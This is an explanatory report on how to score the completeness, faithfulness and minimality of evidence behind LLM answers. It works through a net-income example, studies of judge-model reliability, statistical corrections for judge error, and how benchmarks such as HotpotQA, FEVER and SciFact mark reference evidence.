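# How to Score the Completeness, Faithfulness and Minimality of the Evidence Behind LLM Answers

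## Why a correct answer is not enough

Many products built on large language models present evidence for their answers, such as links to web pages, quoted passages, a highlighted table cell or a list of files. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they usually grade only the answer. Some benchmarks now also test whether the evidence is enough to establish the answer, whether the answer depends on it, and whether any of it is unnecessary.

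Scores for answers and evidence can differ considerably. In *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), models had to mark the region of a PDF that supported each answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 on its answers but 59.0 when the marked region also had to be right.

### The basic terms, on one small example

Take an invented case. Someone asks how a company's net income changed in 2015, and a system answers "net income grew 20% in 2015". The company's documents contain four passages that look relevant:

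- A gives net income of 500 million for 2014.
- B gives net income of 600 million for 2015.
- C, in a summary, repeats the figure in B.
- D gives the headcount.

A claim is the smallest part of an answer that a reader can check on its own, and this answer makes only one. Evidence is the passages, table cells, images, files or records that the system presents for the answer. It is counted in evidence units, which are passages here but might be sentences or page regions elsewhere. Evidence supports a claim when a reader who accepts the evidence must accept the claim. Income rose by 100 million, which is a fifth of 500 million, so a reader who accepts both A and B must accept the 20%, but a reader who accepts only B need not.

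The evidence presented is complete if, taken together, it establishes every claim in the answer. A set of evidence is minimal if it supports the answer but would no longer do so if any one unit were removed.

| Evidence presented | Complete? | Minimal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | No | No | The 2014 figure is missing |
| {B, C} | No | No | Two passages, but only one fact |
| {A, B} | Yes | Yes | Neither passage can go |
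| {A, C} | Yes | Yes | C does the work of B |
| {A, B, C} | Yes | No | Either B or C can go |
| {A, B, C, D} | Yes | No | D can go, and so can B or C |

A minimum set is a supporting set with the fewest units possible. Both minimal sets in the table are also minimum sets, but not every minimal set is one. If the documents also contained a sentence that stated the 20% growth directly, that sentence alone would be the minimum set, while {A, B} would still be minimal at twice the size.

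Completeness is different from coverage, which is the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. If the question had been about income and headcount, the same answer, supported by A and B, would have complete evidence but half the coverage. A system can also misjudge whether its evidence is complete. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests agents that have permission to see only some of the documents, and it scores this judgement separately from the answer. An agent may be right about the documents it can see and still fail to recognize that they are not enough to answer the question.

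Benchmark makers usually mark some evidence as correct for each question, which this report calls reference evidence and many papers call gold evidence. If the makers mark {A, B}, C is a copy of B because it establishes the same fact elsewhere in the sources. A system that cites A and C has made no mistake, although its citations do not match the reference evidence. The reviewers who checked the reference evidence in *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, needed labels for these cases. "Required missing" is an indispensable page that the makers failed to mark, as A would be if they had marked only B. "Duplicate evidence" fits C, and "tangential", for a page related to the question that does not directly support the answer, roughly fits D.

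Researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. Often it means that the evidence supports the response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines it as the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims in an output, and Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, call a response faithful when the evidence available to the model supports what it contains. A response can be faithful in this sense without answering the question, for instance if it only acknowledges that some evidence is missing. The other sense is dependence, which means that the model gave its answer because of the evidence. Here, "faithfulness" means dependence, and "support" refers to the first sense.

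A model that learned the company's results in training may cite A and B, which support the claim, without having used either. Researchers commonly check for this with a removal test, in which they delete or mask evidence and see whether the answer, or its probability, changes. A judge model is a language model that grades answers or evidence. A joint score, such as the 59.0 for GPT-5.4, credits an item only, or mainly, when the answer and evidence are both right.

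### How a right answer comes about without evidence

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. In one experiment from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), six frontier models had to answer questions about a document collection without seeing any of the documents. Random guessing would correctly answer about 3% of the questions, because some were yes-or-no questions and others offered two options.

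Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer correctly without full knowledge. A student with partial knowledge can pick the odd one out, and language models beat chance when they see only the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026) cautions that a model that infers the question from the options and then answers it has more or less done the task. The toolkit therefore flags an item only if models solve it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one.

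A model can also reach a correct answer by recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls it memorisation when a model retrieves a stored fact or definition without constructing anything. Models can also use shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to predict the right answer within one set of questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) helps to distinguish the two. It fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-7B, on only the text of benchmarks that ask about images and video. The model's score rose by 17.9 points on one benchmark built from question templates and by 13.1 on another, so many of the answers could be predicted from the wording alone. The same training made little difference on MMMU, a benchmark that relies heavily on subject knowledge. Yet GPT-4o, now an older model, had answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, which suggests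 that it had already learned the answers. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses a similar design for medical images, in which one model is given only the options and another is given the question and options but no image.

How much a model gains from such patterns is hard to measure, partly because the result depends on the prompt's wording. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on image questions with the images missing. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and told the model to guess than when it didn't mention the missing image. The paper tentatively suggests that, without that notice, the model exploits regularities too subtle for people to find by hand. If so, asking a model to guess underestimates how accurately it can answer without the image.

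Outsiders usually cannot tell how a commercial model reached a given answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) makes this point about video benchmarks. Nobody outside the company can inspect the training data to verify whether the model had seen a particular item. Removing the video, removing the question and shuffling the options each rule out only some explanations.

Readers need evidence when they can't check for themselves whether an answer is right, because an answer that is right by luck can read the same as a well-founded one. A doctor reading a summary of treatment advice usually can't check it, nor can a lawyer who wants to know what a contract requires. Ma and colleagues name legal consultation, financial auditing and evidence-based medicine as fields where decisions rest on evidence. An auditor who reads that an account exceeded its limit needs the value of the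 account, the limit, and the units and dates of both. Someone who orders a long research report to avoid reading the sources needs evidence for nearly every sentence.

### EviDial: correct labels, missing evidence

*EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) uses depression interviews to measure, in unusual detail, the gap between giving a correct answer and having good evidence for it. It studies benchmarks that pair an interview transcript with the person's scores on a depression scale. A model reads the transcript and predicts whether each symptom is present. The benchmark labels a symptom "present" if its score is above zero.

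Suppose the interview never covers sleep. A model that predicts no sleep disturbance may well match the label, and the benchmark will then count the prediction as correct. The transcript would justify that prediction if the person had said she sleeps well, but it does not when nobody asked her.

The collection holds 382 dialogues: 99 Chinese psychiatric interviews (the PDCH dataset), 271 English interviews about distress (E-DAIC) and 12 scripted dialogues. The researchers excluded the scripted dialogues and repeat visits from the main analysis, which left 343 people. Pairing each person with eight symptoms gave 2,744 person-symptom pairs, which they call cells.

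Every cell has one of four evidence labels: absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. A statement counts only if it is about the interviewee (not, say, her mother), falls within the period the scale covers, addresses the relevant parts of the symptom, and is not retracted later in the interview. One qualifying sign can establish that a symptom is present, but absence is harder to establish because the interview has to cover every component.

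Three judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the labelling. They returned 5,240 valid judgements, fewer than two per cell on average, and Gemini judged none of the Chinese interviews. Xu and colleagues merged the votes with latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates the hidden true label from the votes and each judge's pattern of errors.

On the merged labels, 82.8% of cells lack sufficient evidence. Evidence is absent in 42.6% of all cells and partial in 40.2%. The results differ greatly by source, however. Evidence is sufficient in 74.1% of PDCH cells but only 1.9% of E-DAIC cells, and E-DAIC supplies 79% of all cells. The two sources differ in language, interview type and scale, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The researchers had also used a language model to reformat the E-DAIC transcripts, without an independent check that the clinical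 meaning was preserved.

They then tested three lightweight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Plus) on 87 cells, using four ways of prompting. Under direct prompting, each model got 52 cells right. All three were right on the same 42 cells. Only 8 of these had sufficient evidence for the predicted label, while 28 had partial or absent evidence and 6 had sufficient evidence for the opposite label.

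The main measure is the unsupported-correct rate, (U + D) / (N − R). U counts correct predictions whose evidence is absent, partial or conflicting, D counts correct predictions where sufficient evidence points the other way, N is the number of planned predictions, and R counts predictions whose evidence label remained unresolved, of which there were none in this test. The rate ranged from 20.7% to 54.0% across the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Between 69.2% and 96.9% of the correct predictions were unsupported. Requiring a decisive quotation from the patient did not help. Letting the model abstain when it judged the context insufficient lowered the rate to between 20.7% and 40.2%, but the models then answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of the cells, and at least 69% of their correct predictions still lacked support.

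These results concern what accuracy on these benchmarks can prove, and they reveal less about the models than they may seem to. If 82.8% of all cells lack sufficient evidence, then a model whose accuracy was unrelated to the evidence would have about the same share of unsupported cases among its correct predictions. The measured shares fall both above and below that figure. Xu and colleagues note that this pattern is expected if the models mainly share the same shortage of evidence, and they decline to infer how the models reach their predictions.

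The labels are also skewed, because no cell in the merged set is labelled as having sufficient evidence that a symptom is absent. Every correct "no" therefore counts as unsupported, whatever the person said. This seems to be partly due to errors by the judges. When the researchers inserted an explicit denial into transcripts, Gemini labelled it sufficient evidence of absence in 10 of 16 valid judgements and Claude in none of 5.

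That was one of several tests with edited transcripts, for which the researchers knew the correct label. They had set a pass mark of 85% accuracy, but the best result for any judge on any type of failure was 20 out of 61. Human annotators recovered the intended label in 80% to 92% of cases. The merging method also affects the labels. A simple plurality vote gives a different label in 13.3% of the cells that both methods decide, and it made fewer errors than the merged labels on the edited transcripts.

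Agreement among judges is also hard to interpret. An earlier panel of five judge set-ups was unanimous on 73.1% of cells, yet a measure of how much their votes overlapped rated them as equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. I would not rely on the 1.4 figure. Xu and colleagues show in their appendix that five judges who each made independent errors 5% of the time would score 1.38, because they would usually all be right.

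The best evidence for the main finding is a human check. Two annotators labeled 120 cells without seeing the automated labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The human labels matched the merged automated labels in 76.5% of cases. When the researchers used the human labels to re-score the overlapping part of the model test, the unsupported share of correct predictions averaged 79.1%, compared with 81.8% with the automated labels. The automated judges' errors therefore don't seem to explain the gap, at least in this small sample, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

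### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are a more everyday example than a transcript that leaves out the symptom. They are machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to sources. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 Overviews that appeared. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the text into claims and compare 98,020 of them with the full text of the cited pages.

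The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not address 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. An unsupported claim may be true, but the reader can't confirm that from the cited pages.

For trending searches, a fair estimate seems to be between 5% and 11%. Two annotators re-labelled 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with the model on 98. Both errors were too generous to Google. A bigger source of doubt is that the researchers excluded pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cites such a page were supported there, the rate would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. Weather searches also raise the figure, because forecast pages changed before the crawler reached them.

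The result looks much worse on harder medical questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, with an interval from 45% to 69%. Medicine itself is unlikely to be the reason, since health was the best-supported topic in the study of trending searches, at 94.8%. The questions were longer and more complex, and the checking was different. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier called HallOumi, which found support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements, while human coders found it for 67%, and they corrected for this difference. They also looked for support only in the pages attached to each statement, whereas the trending-search study accepted support from any page that the Overview cited.

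More surprisingly, accuracy, graded against physicians' criteria, had no relation to support (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness of content, about the same as the 39.2% earned by those with citations. The model may rely more on its training than on the pages, it may write the answer first and then look for matching links, or the pages themselves may be out of date. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

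The start-up Oumi found a similar result when it tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Overviews answered 85% of questions from the SimpleQA benchmark correctly with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The 56% is probably too high because Oumi used HallOumi, a strict checker, but that strictness less easily explains the rise.

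### When the answer alone will do

These results also give some reason to score only the answers. Someone who wants the right answer as often as possible should pick the most accurate system, and if accuracy can rise while support falls, that person has little reason to care about the links. Evidence may also add little where a long record has established a system's accuracy on one kind of question.

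The case for scoring only the answer is even stronger when anyone can easily test the output. If a program comes with good tests, running them is a better guide to whether it works than a list of the pages the model consulted, because evidence is a substitute for a check the reader can't make. Answer keys are also often clean, whereas the labels in EviDial came from judges that failed their own tests. A noisy evidence score could rank systems less accurately than an answer score would.

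Additional evidence can also be redundant. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a judge model decides whether a mathematical statement has been translated correctly into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The judge was right 84.5% of the time on its own and 84.0% with the proof checker's results added to its prompt. The results didn't improve its accuracy because it had already caught most of the faults. But when the researchers let the checker overrule the judge, seven verdicts changed, five of them for the better, so the evidence did help in a few cases where the judge had been wrong.

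Scoring only the answers has limits. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. An accuracy figure describes the population it was measured on and may not hold for another. For example, a model might learn that most people in a set of interviews score zero on sleep disturbance, and keep predicting zero in a clinic where most patients sleep badly. Even a figure that holds up is an average. A patient with a question about one drug needs to know whether that particular answer is right, and can't work that out from knowing that Overviews got 91% of SimpleQA right.

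## Judging whether a source supports a claim

To check an answer, a person or a judge model has to decide whether its sources support it. The scores for completeness and minimality depend on this decision.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the system in the net income example now writes: "Net income grew 20% in 2015. It was the company's best year since 2008, and headcount stayed flat." It cites A and B for the first sentence and D for the second. According to D, headcount was 4,000 at the end of 2014 and 3,600 at the end of 2015.

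The grader first splits the answer into three claims, about income growth, the best year and headcount. The grader needs fixed rules for this step in advance. *Replayable Financial Agents* lists what an evaluator must define: how to extract claims, how much numerical error to tolerate, how several pieces of evidence may jointly support a claim, and how to handle unresolved claims. The rule on joint support determines whether the income claim counts as supported, because that claim needs both A and B.

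The grader then makes each claim readable on its own. "It was the company's best year since 2008" becomes "2015 was the company's best year since 2008", though it's still unclear whether "best" refers to income or sales. The missing words are often in the question. In an example from *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), someone asks when the first dinosaurs lived and gets the reply "230 million years ago", so the claim to check is that the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago. A grader who adds the wrong words will check a claim that the system never made.

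The grader next makes a mostly mechanical check that the cited source exists and contains any words the answer quotes. The grader opens the link or looks up the document, then searches for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing. This catches invented sources and quotations, but a genuine quotation may still not support the claim. The grader also needs the source as it was when the system answered. Web pages change, as the forecast pages did in the study of Google's AI Overviews, and records get lost. In the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents*, the software rewrote some logs and replaced the tools' outputs with empty lists, so nobody could use those logs to judge support.

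Finally, the grader decides how the source bears on the claim. A useful test, taken from the judge model's instructions in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), is whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the claim. In the example, A and B fully support the income claim. No passage mentions 2008, so the best-year claim has no support. D contradicts the headcount claim.

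"Partial support" has two meanings. Thakur and colleagues, who grade whole sentences, use it when the source backs only some of the information in a sentence. A single claim can also have partial support if the source supplies only some of the facts needed to infer it, as B does for the income claim. Splitting sentences into claims removes most cases of the first kind but none of the second.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates claims that the source contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts, which not every scheme does. In one example, an answer gives German unemployment in 2020 as 4.31% when the cited page gives 3.81%. In another, the answer names a record petrol price in California that doesn't appear in the cited article. Unlike the first answer, the second doesn't conflict with its source and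 may well be right.

Some of the hardest cases to judge involve small changes in wording. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested models on questions about immigration, university admissions and software. The reference material for one question said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, but a model answered that "the score needed is 6.5". Under his rules, dropping "most" counts as an unsupported addition, but a paraphrase that keeps the meaning is allowed.

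### AIS and AutoAIS

The best-known human standard is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. As Bohnet and colleagues apply it, raters see a question, an answer and a source passage. They judge the answer attributable only if they can interpret everything in it and the passage fully supports all of it. Five trained raters judged each answer, for 1,000 questions per system, and the majority decided.

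By design, AIS does not measure whether the answer is true. For example, an outdated page can fully support an outdated claim. AIS also does not show that the system used the passage, which is a question of dependence rather than support.

AutoAIS replaces the raters with a classifier trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The classifier takes the passage, the question and the answer, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Bohnet and colleagues count an answer as attributable if its score is 0.5 or higher.

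In experiments from 2022, AutoAIS was good at comparing systems. Its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human scores across systems, but the correlation on individual questions was much lower and varied from system to system. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves were accurate. AutoAIS gave the best system 66.3%, close to the 65.5% from human raters, but it gave a system built with little training data 41.9%, compared with 48.6% from the raters. It therefore overstated the gap between the two systems.

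AutoAIS also became less reliable when systems used it to choose their evidence. Some systems searched 50 passages and cited the one with the highest AutoAIS score. Raters scored the results lower than their AutoAIS scores would usually predict, which suggests that the search partly selected passages that the classifier had misjudged.

### Supported claims divided by all claims

The usual score for an answer is its share of supported claims, which is one third for the invented answer about the company. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, measures this share against the supplied context. Its name for this score is "faithfulness", which here means support.

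The score depends on how the grader splits the answer into claims. If the system added "the company reported its net income for 2015", which B supports, its score would rise from one third to one half, but the answer would be no more useful. A claim the sources contradict also scores zero, the same as one they don't mention. An answer with no checkable claims has no score, and *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends reporting this instead of awarding full marks.

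The TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an annual comparison of systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives each sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The average over cited sentences is its version of citation precision, and the average over all sentences is its version of citation recall. One 2024 entry scored 0.698 for precision but only 0.445 for recall, because many of its sentences had no citation.

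### How reliable are automatic judges?

#### AttributionBench

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets in which people had marked whether evidence supports a claim. It reduces all the labels to yes or no and balances the two. The results are dated, since the strongest models tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After training on the benchmark's examples, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of about 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

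That average hides a tendency to accept unsupported claims. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning accepted an unsupported claim in 32.8% of cases. Half of the cases were unsupported, so it accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims. It rejected only 16% of the supported ones. On a set of short factual questions, the same model accepted about 31% of the unsupported claims and rejected 6% of the supported ones.

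Larger models weren't always better. The 11-billion-parameter classifier commonly used for AutoAIS averaged 72.2% on the four datasets whose training examples the benchmark includes and 80.5% on the other three. GPT-4 averaged 73.3% and 78.9% respectively, even when it reasoned step by step.

Li and colleagues examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. They attributed over 66% to the model missing details, such as numbers and events, or failing to draw an inference that a person would draw. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page while the model saw only an extract. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the extract alone may not support the claim.

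#### CAQA and claims that need several sources

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested judges on claims that need more than one source. Their benchmark, CAQA, has 161,174 examples, each labelled supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. They generated the examples from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They created partial support by deleting a fact that the answer needs, and contradictions by replacing the answer in the evidence with another item of the same type. ChatGPT then turned the facts into passages.

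CAQA distinguishes four ways facts combine. For each, the table gives an invented claim and the share of cases that GPT-4 labelled correctly after seeing a few worked examples.

| Combination | Claim | Evidence | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Ines directed the film | One passage says so | 74.5% |
| Union | The firm has offices in Lyon and Porto | One passage for each office | 55.9% |
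| Intersection | Ines wrote and directed the film | One passage for each role | 47.3% |
| Concatenation | The film's director was born in Porto | One passage names Ines as director, another gives her birthplace | 49.2% |

GPT-4 was the best of the 25 evaluators without extra training, at 68.0% overall. The others included GPT-4o and open models from the same period, so these results are also becoming dated. Partial support was the hardest label for almost all the evaluators, which often labeled it as full support. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.52 on partial support and 0.79 on full support. Words shared by the claim and the passage led to errors. For example, if an answer names the composer of a video game's soundtrack and the source only names the game's designer, an evaluator may accept the source because both mention the game.

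Training on CAQA raised five models' scores to between 92.6% and 94.2%, but much of that gain seems specific to how the benchmark was made. Vicuna-13B, one of the five, scored 93.3% on CAQA but only 38% on 215 hand-labelled examples from another benchmark. A little training on the new data raised the latter score to 52%.

Breaking a claim into smaller facts did not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues tested this on 200 partially supported answers. Human annotators judged that the citations supported 58% of the smaller facts, compared with 84% for GPT-4 and 18% or 19% for the models trained on CAQA. CAQA also leaves out arithmetic, so it can't measure how well a judge would handle the claim that income grew by 20%.

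#### People and models at TREC

Human labels are an imperfect standard. For the 2024 TREC track, both GPT-4o, now an older model, and assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged sentences from 45 systems on 36 topics. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched the model's on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs.

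The published label counts imply that two judges who assigned labels at random, at the same rates as GPT-4o and the assessors, would agree about 34% of the time. The actual agreement of 56% is therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-4o was also more generous, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise probably came from the assessors deferring to the model, so the higher agreement isn't good evidence that the model was right.

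Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to re-judge 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. Where the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of passages, and had sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew it. GPT-4o had missed the ends of sentences and labelled passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the claim. The researchers conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The re-check supports that conclusion only modestly, because it relied on one person and covered only disputed pairs.

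The case for using a model to rank systems is stronger. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.79 between the human and GPT-4o rankings. But both judges looked only at the first passage cited for each sentence, so a sentence that needs two passages together could not be rated fully supported.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which kept the three labels and the first-passage rule. GPT-OSS 120B replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge of support, and the questions became longer, with several parts. In the separate task of judging the relevance of retrieved documents, a group of models ranked whole systems much as the NIST assessors did but agreed with them less on individual questions. AutoAIS had shown the same pattern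 in 2022.

#### RAGAS when the right response is "I don't know"

Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot shows how a support score can fail when the sources cover only part of a question. He wrote 30 cases, each with a three-part question, and most supplied material for only one or two parts. A good response answers those parts and states that it can't answer the rest.

Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and compared his labels with the results from RAGAS, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model. He compared them on whether a response contained any unsupported claim, which for RAGAS meant any score below 1. RAGAS matched his labels on 15 of the 20. But it scored every response below 1, including the five he considered clean, so calling every response faulty would have matched just as many. No other cut-off separated the clean responses from the faulty ones. Mohammadi's own judge, which used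 the same model with rules written for the task, matched his labels on 19.

RAGAS counted everything the material did not state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on its figures and "I don't have that information". By that standard, it might also reject the claim that income grew by 20%. Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. The sample is small, and he both wrote the rules and labelled the responses. But the cause is clear enough to expect the same problem wherever the correct response is to admit ignorance.

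His pilot also shows that the choice of judge can change the result of a comparison. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it scored 54% of the question parts as handled correctly in its own responses and 44% in Llama 3.1 8B's. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. Sonnet was stricter and found more unsupported additions in both models' answers.

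### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can often correct the average it reports. Suppose 70% of claims are supported, and a judge accepts 90% of the supported claims and 20% of the unsupported ones. The judge accepts 0.9 × 70% = 63% of all claims correctly and 0.2 × 30% = 6% wrongly, so it reports an average of 69%.

The report is nearly right, although 13% of the verdicts are wrong. The judge rejects 7% of all claims that it should accept and accepts 6% that it should reject, and the two errors almost cancel. They don't cancel at other levels of support:

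| True share supported | Share the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

The judge scores bad systems too high and good ones too low, so a true gap of 65 points between the worst and best systems in the table shrinks to 45.5.

The correction reverses the calculation. Let *a* be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Then:

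true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

For the example, the formula gives (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for judge models.

Researchers have to estimate *a* and *f* from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates, which can be large. If the 90% and 20% came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims respectively, that uncertainty alone would extend the interval about 7 points either side of the corrected 70%.

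The correction magnifies errors more when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between *a* and *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when that difference is small. For the judge in the example, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 1.4 points after correction. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 accepted 84% of supported claims and about 66% of unsupported ones, so the same error becomes more than 5 points. In Mohammadi's pilot, RAGAS passed none of the clean or faulty responses, so *a* and *f* were both zero and no correction was possible.

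The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the claims being scored. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs, and applied the correction to 65,704. The assumption is doubtful for judgements of support, since GPT-4 accepted twice as large a share of unsupported claims on ExpertQA as on short factual questions. Error rates measured on one subject may therefore give the wrong correction on another.

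Error rates must also be measured in the same unit as the score they correct, so rates measured on sentences can't correct a score that counts claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, measured how many patterns of fault its judge caught, but the rate to be corrected counted turns in a conversation, so the paper presents its correction only as an illustration. The judge reported no faults in the main batch, and the paper concludes that only independent human labels could then put a limit on the true rate.

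An alternative called PPI++ starts with an estimate from human labels and uses the judge to adjust it. Suppose people find that 68% of the claims in a sample are supported, while the judge marks 66% of that sample and 69% of the full set as supported. The supported share appears to be 3 points higher in the full set than in the sample, so the estimate rises from 68% towards 71%. How far it rises depends on a weight that researchers choose to make the estimate as precise as possible. PPI++ needs human labels for each system under test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of error rates if the judge's error rates are the same for every system.

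Neither method corrects individual verdicts, and errors accumulate when an answer passes only if all its claims do. If the judge in the example makes its errors independently, it passes a fully supported five-claim answer only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time and a ten-claim one 35% of the time. It also passes an answer with four supported claims and one unsupported claim 0.9⁴ × 0.2 = 13% of the time. To pass 90% of fully supported five-claim answers, it would have to accept about 98% of supported claims.

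In practice, a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because claims in one answer often share a source, a topic and a style of wording. If all the errors were in the same few answers, the judge would pass as many as 90% of the fully supported ones.

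## Building the reference evidence

Judging support requires reading only the evidence a system presents, but checking whether the system missed something, or grading its evidence automatically, also requires reference evidence. Marking this evidence is easy for the net income example but much harder for a long report or all of Wikipedia. Benchmark makers either ask people to mark the evidence or hide parts of a document to see which ones a model needs to answer. Both methods can miss other evidence that would have supported the answer equally well.

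### Evidence marked by people

For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), each crowd worker saw two Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer (the "supporting facts"). The dataset contains about 113,000 questions.

One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The five sentences the worker marked establish the answer, Malfunkshun, but they aren't a minimal set. Four of them seem to be enough without the one that says only that Mother Love Bone was a rock band formed in Seattle in 1987.

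Each question has one set of supporting facts. The workers saw only two paragraphs, so they couldn't mark the same fact where it appeared in a third. This matters most in the version of the task where systems search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Some questions also needed only one paragraph. Yang and colleagues moved 18,089 questions, most of them of this kind, into an easy training set, but a manual check found that about 8% of the harder development questions still didn't need both paragraphs.

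*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) separated writing claims from finding evidence for or against them. Annotators first wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering them. Annotators who didn't know which sentence a claim came from then looked for sentences that supported or refuted it. They had to ask themselves whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe the claim was true or false.

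In FEVER, if different sets of sentences support a claim equally well, a system needs to return only one complete set. About 17% of claims need several sentences together. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

The guidelines advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, so they missed a lot of evidence. For 1% of the data, Thorne and colleagues asked experts to search all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence, with no suggested time limit. Measured against the experts' evidence, nearly everything the ordinary annotators marked was valid (95.4% precision), but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found (72.4% recall). Many of the missing sentences were nearly interchangeable. For "Akshay Kumar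 is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings.

Some of the marked evidence was also incomplete. When the researchers checked 227 examples themselves, they found that in most of the errors the label was correct but the evidence was insufficient. People easily fill gaps from their own knowledge. An annotator might reject "Shakira is Canadian" after reading that she is a Colombian singer, but that sentence doesn't rule out dual citizenship.

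*Fact or Fiction* (2020), which introduced the SciFact dataset, collects minimal sets directly. Annotators compare a scientific claim with the abstract of a paper cited for it and mark rationales, which are minimal sets of sentences that justify the label. An abstract can have several rationales, but no sentence can belong to more than one. That rule would exclude one of the two minimal sets in the net income example, because {A, B} and {A, C} share A. SciFact's annotators looked only at cited abstracts and found evidence in 63% of them.

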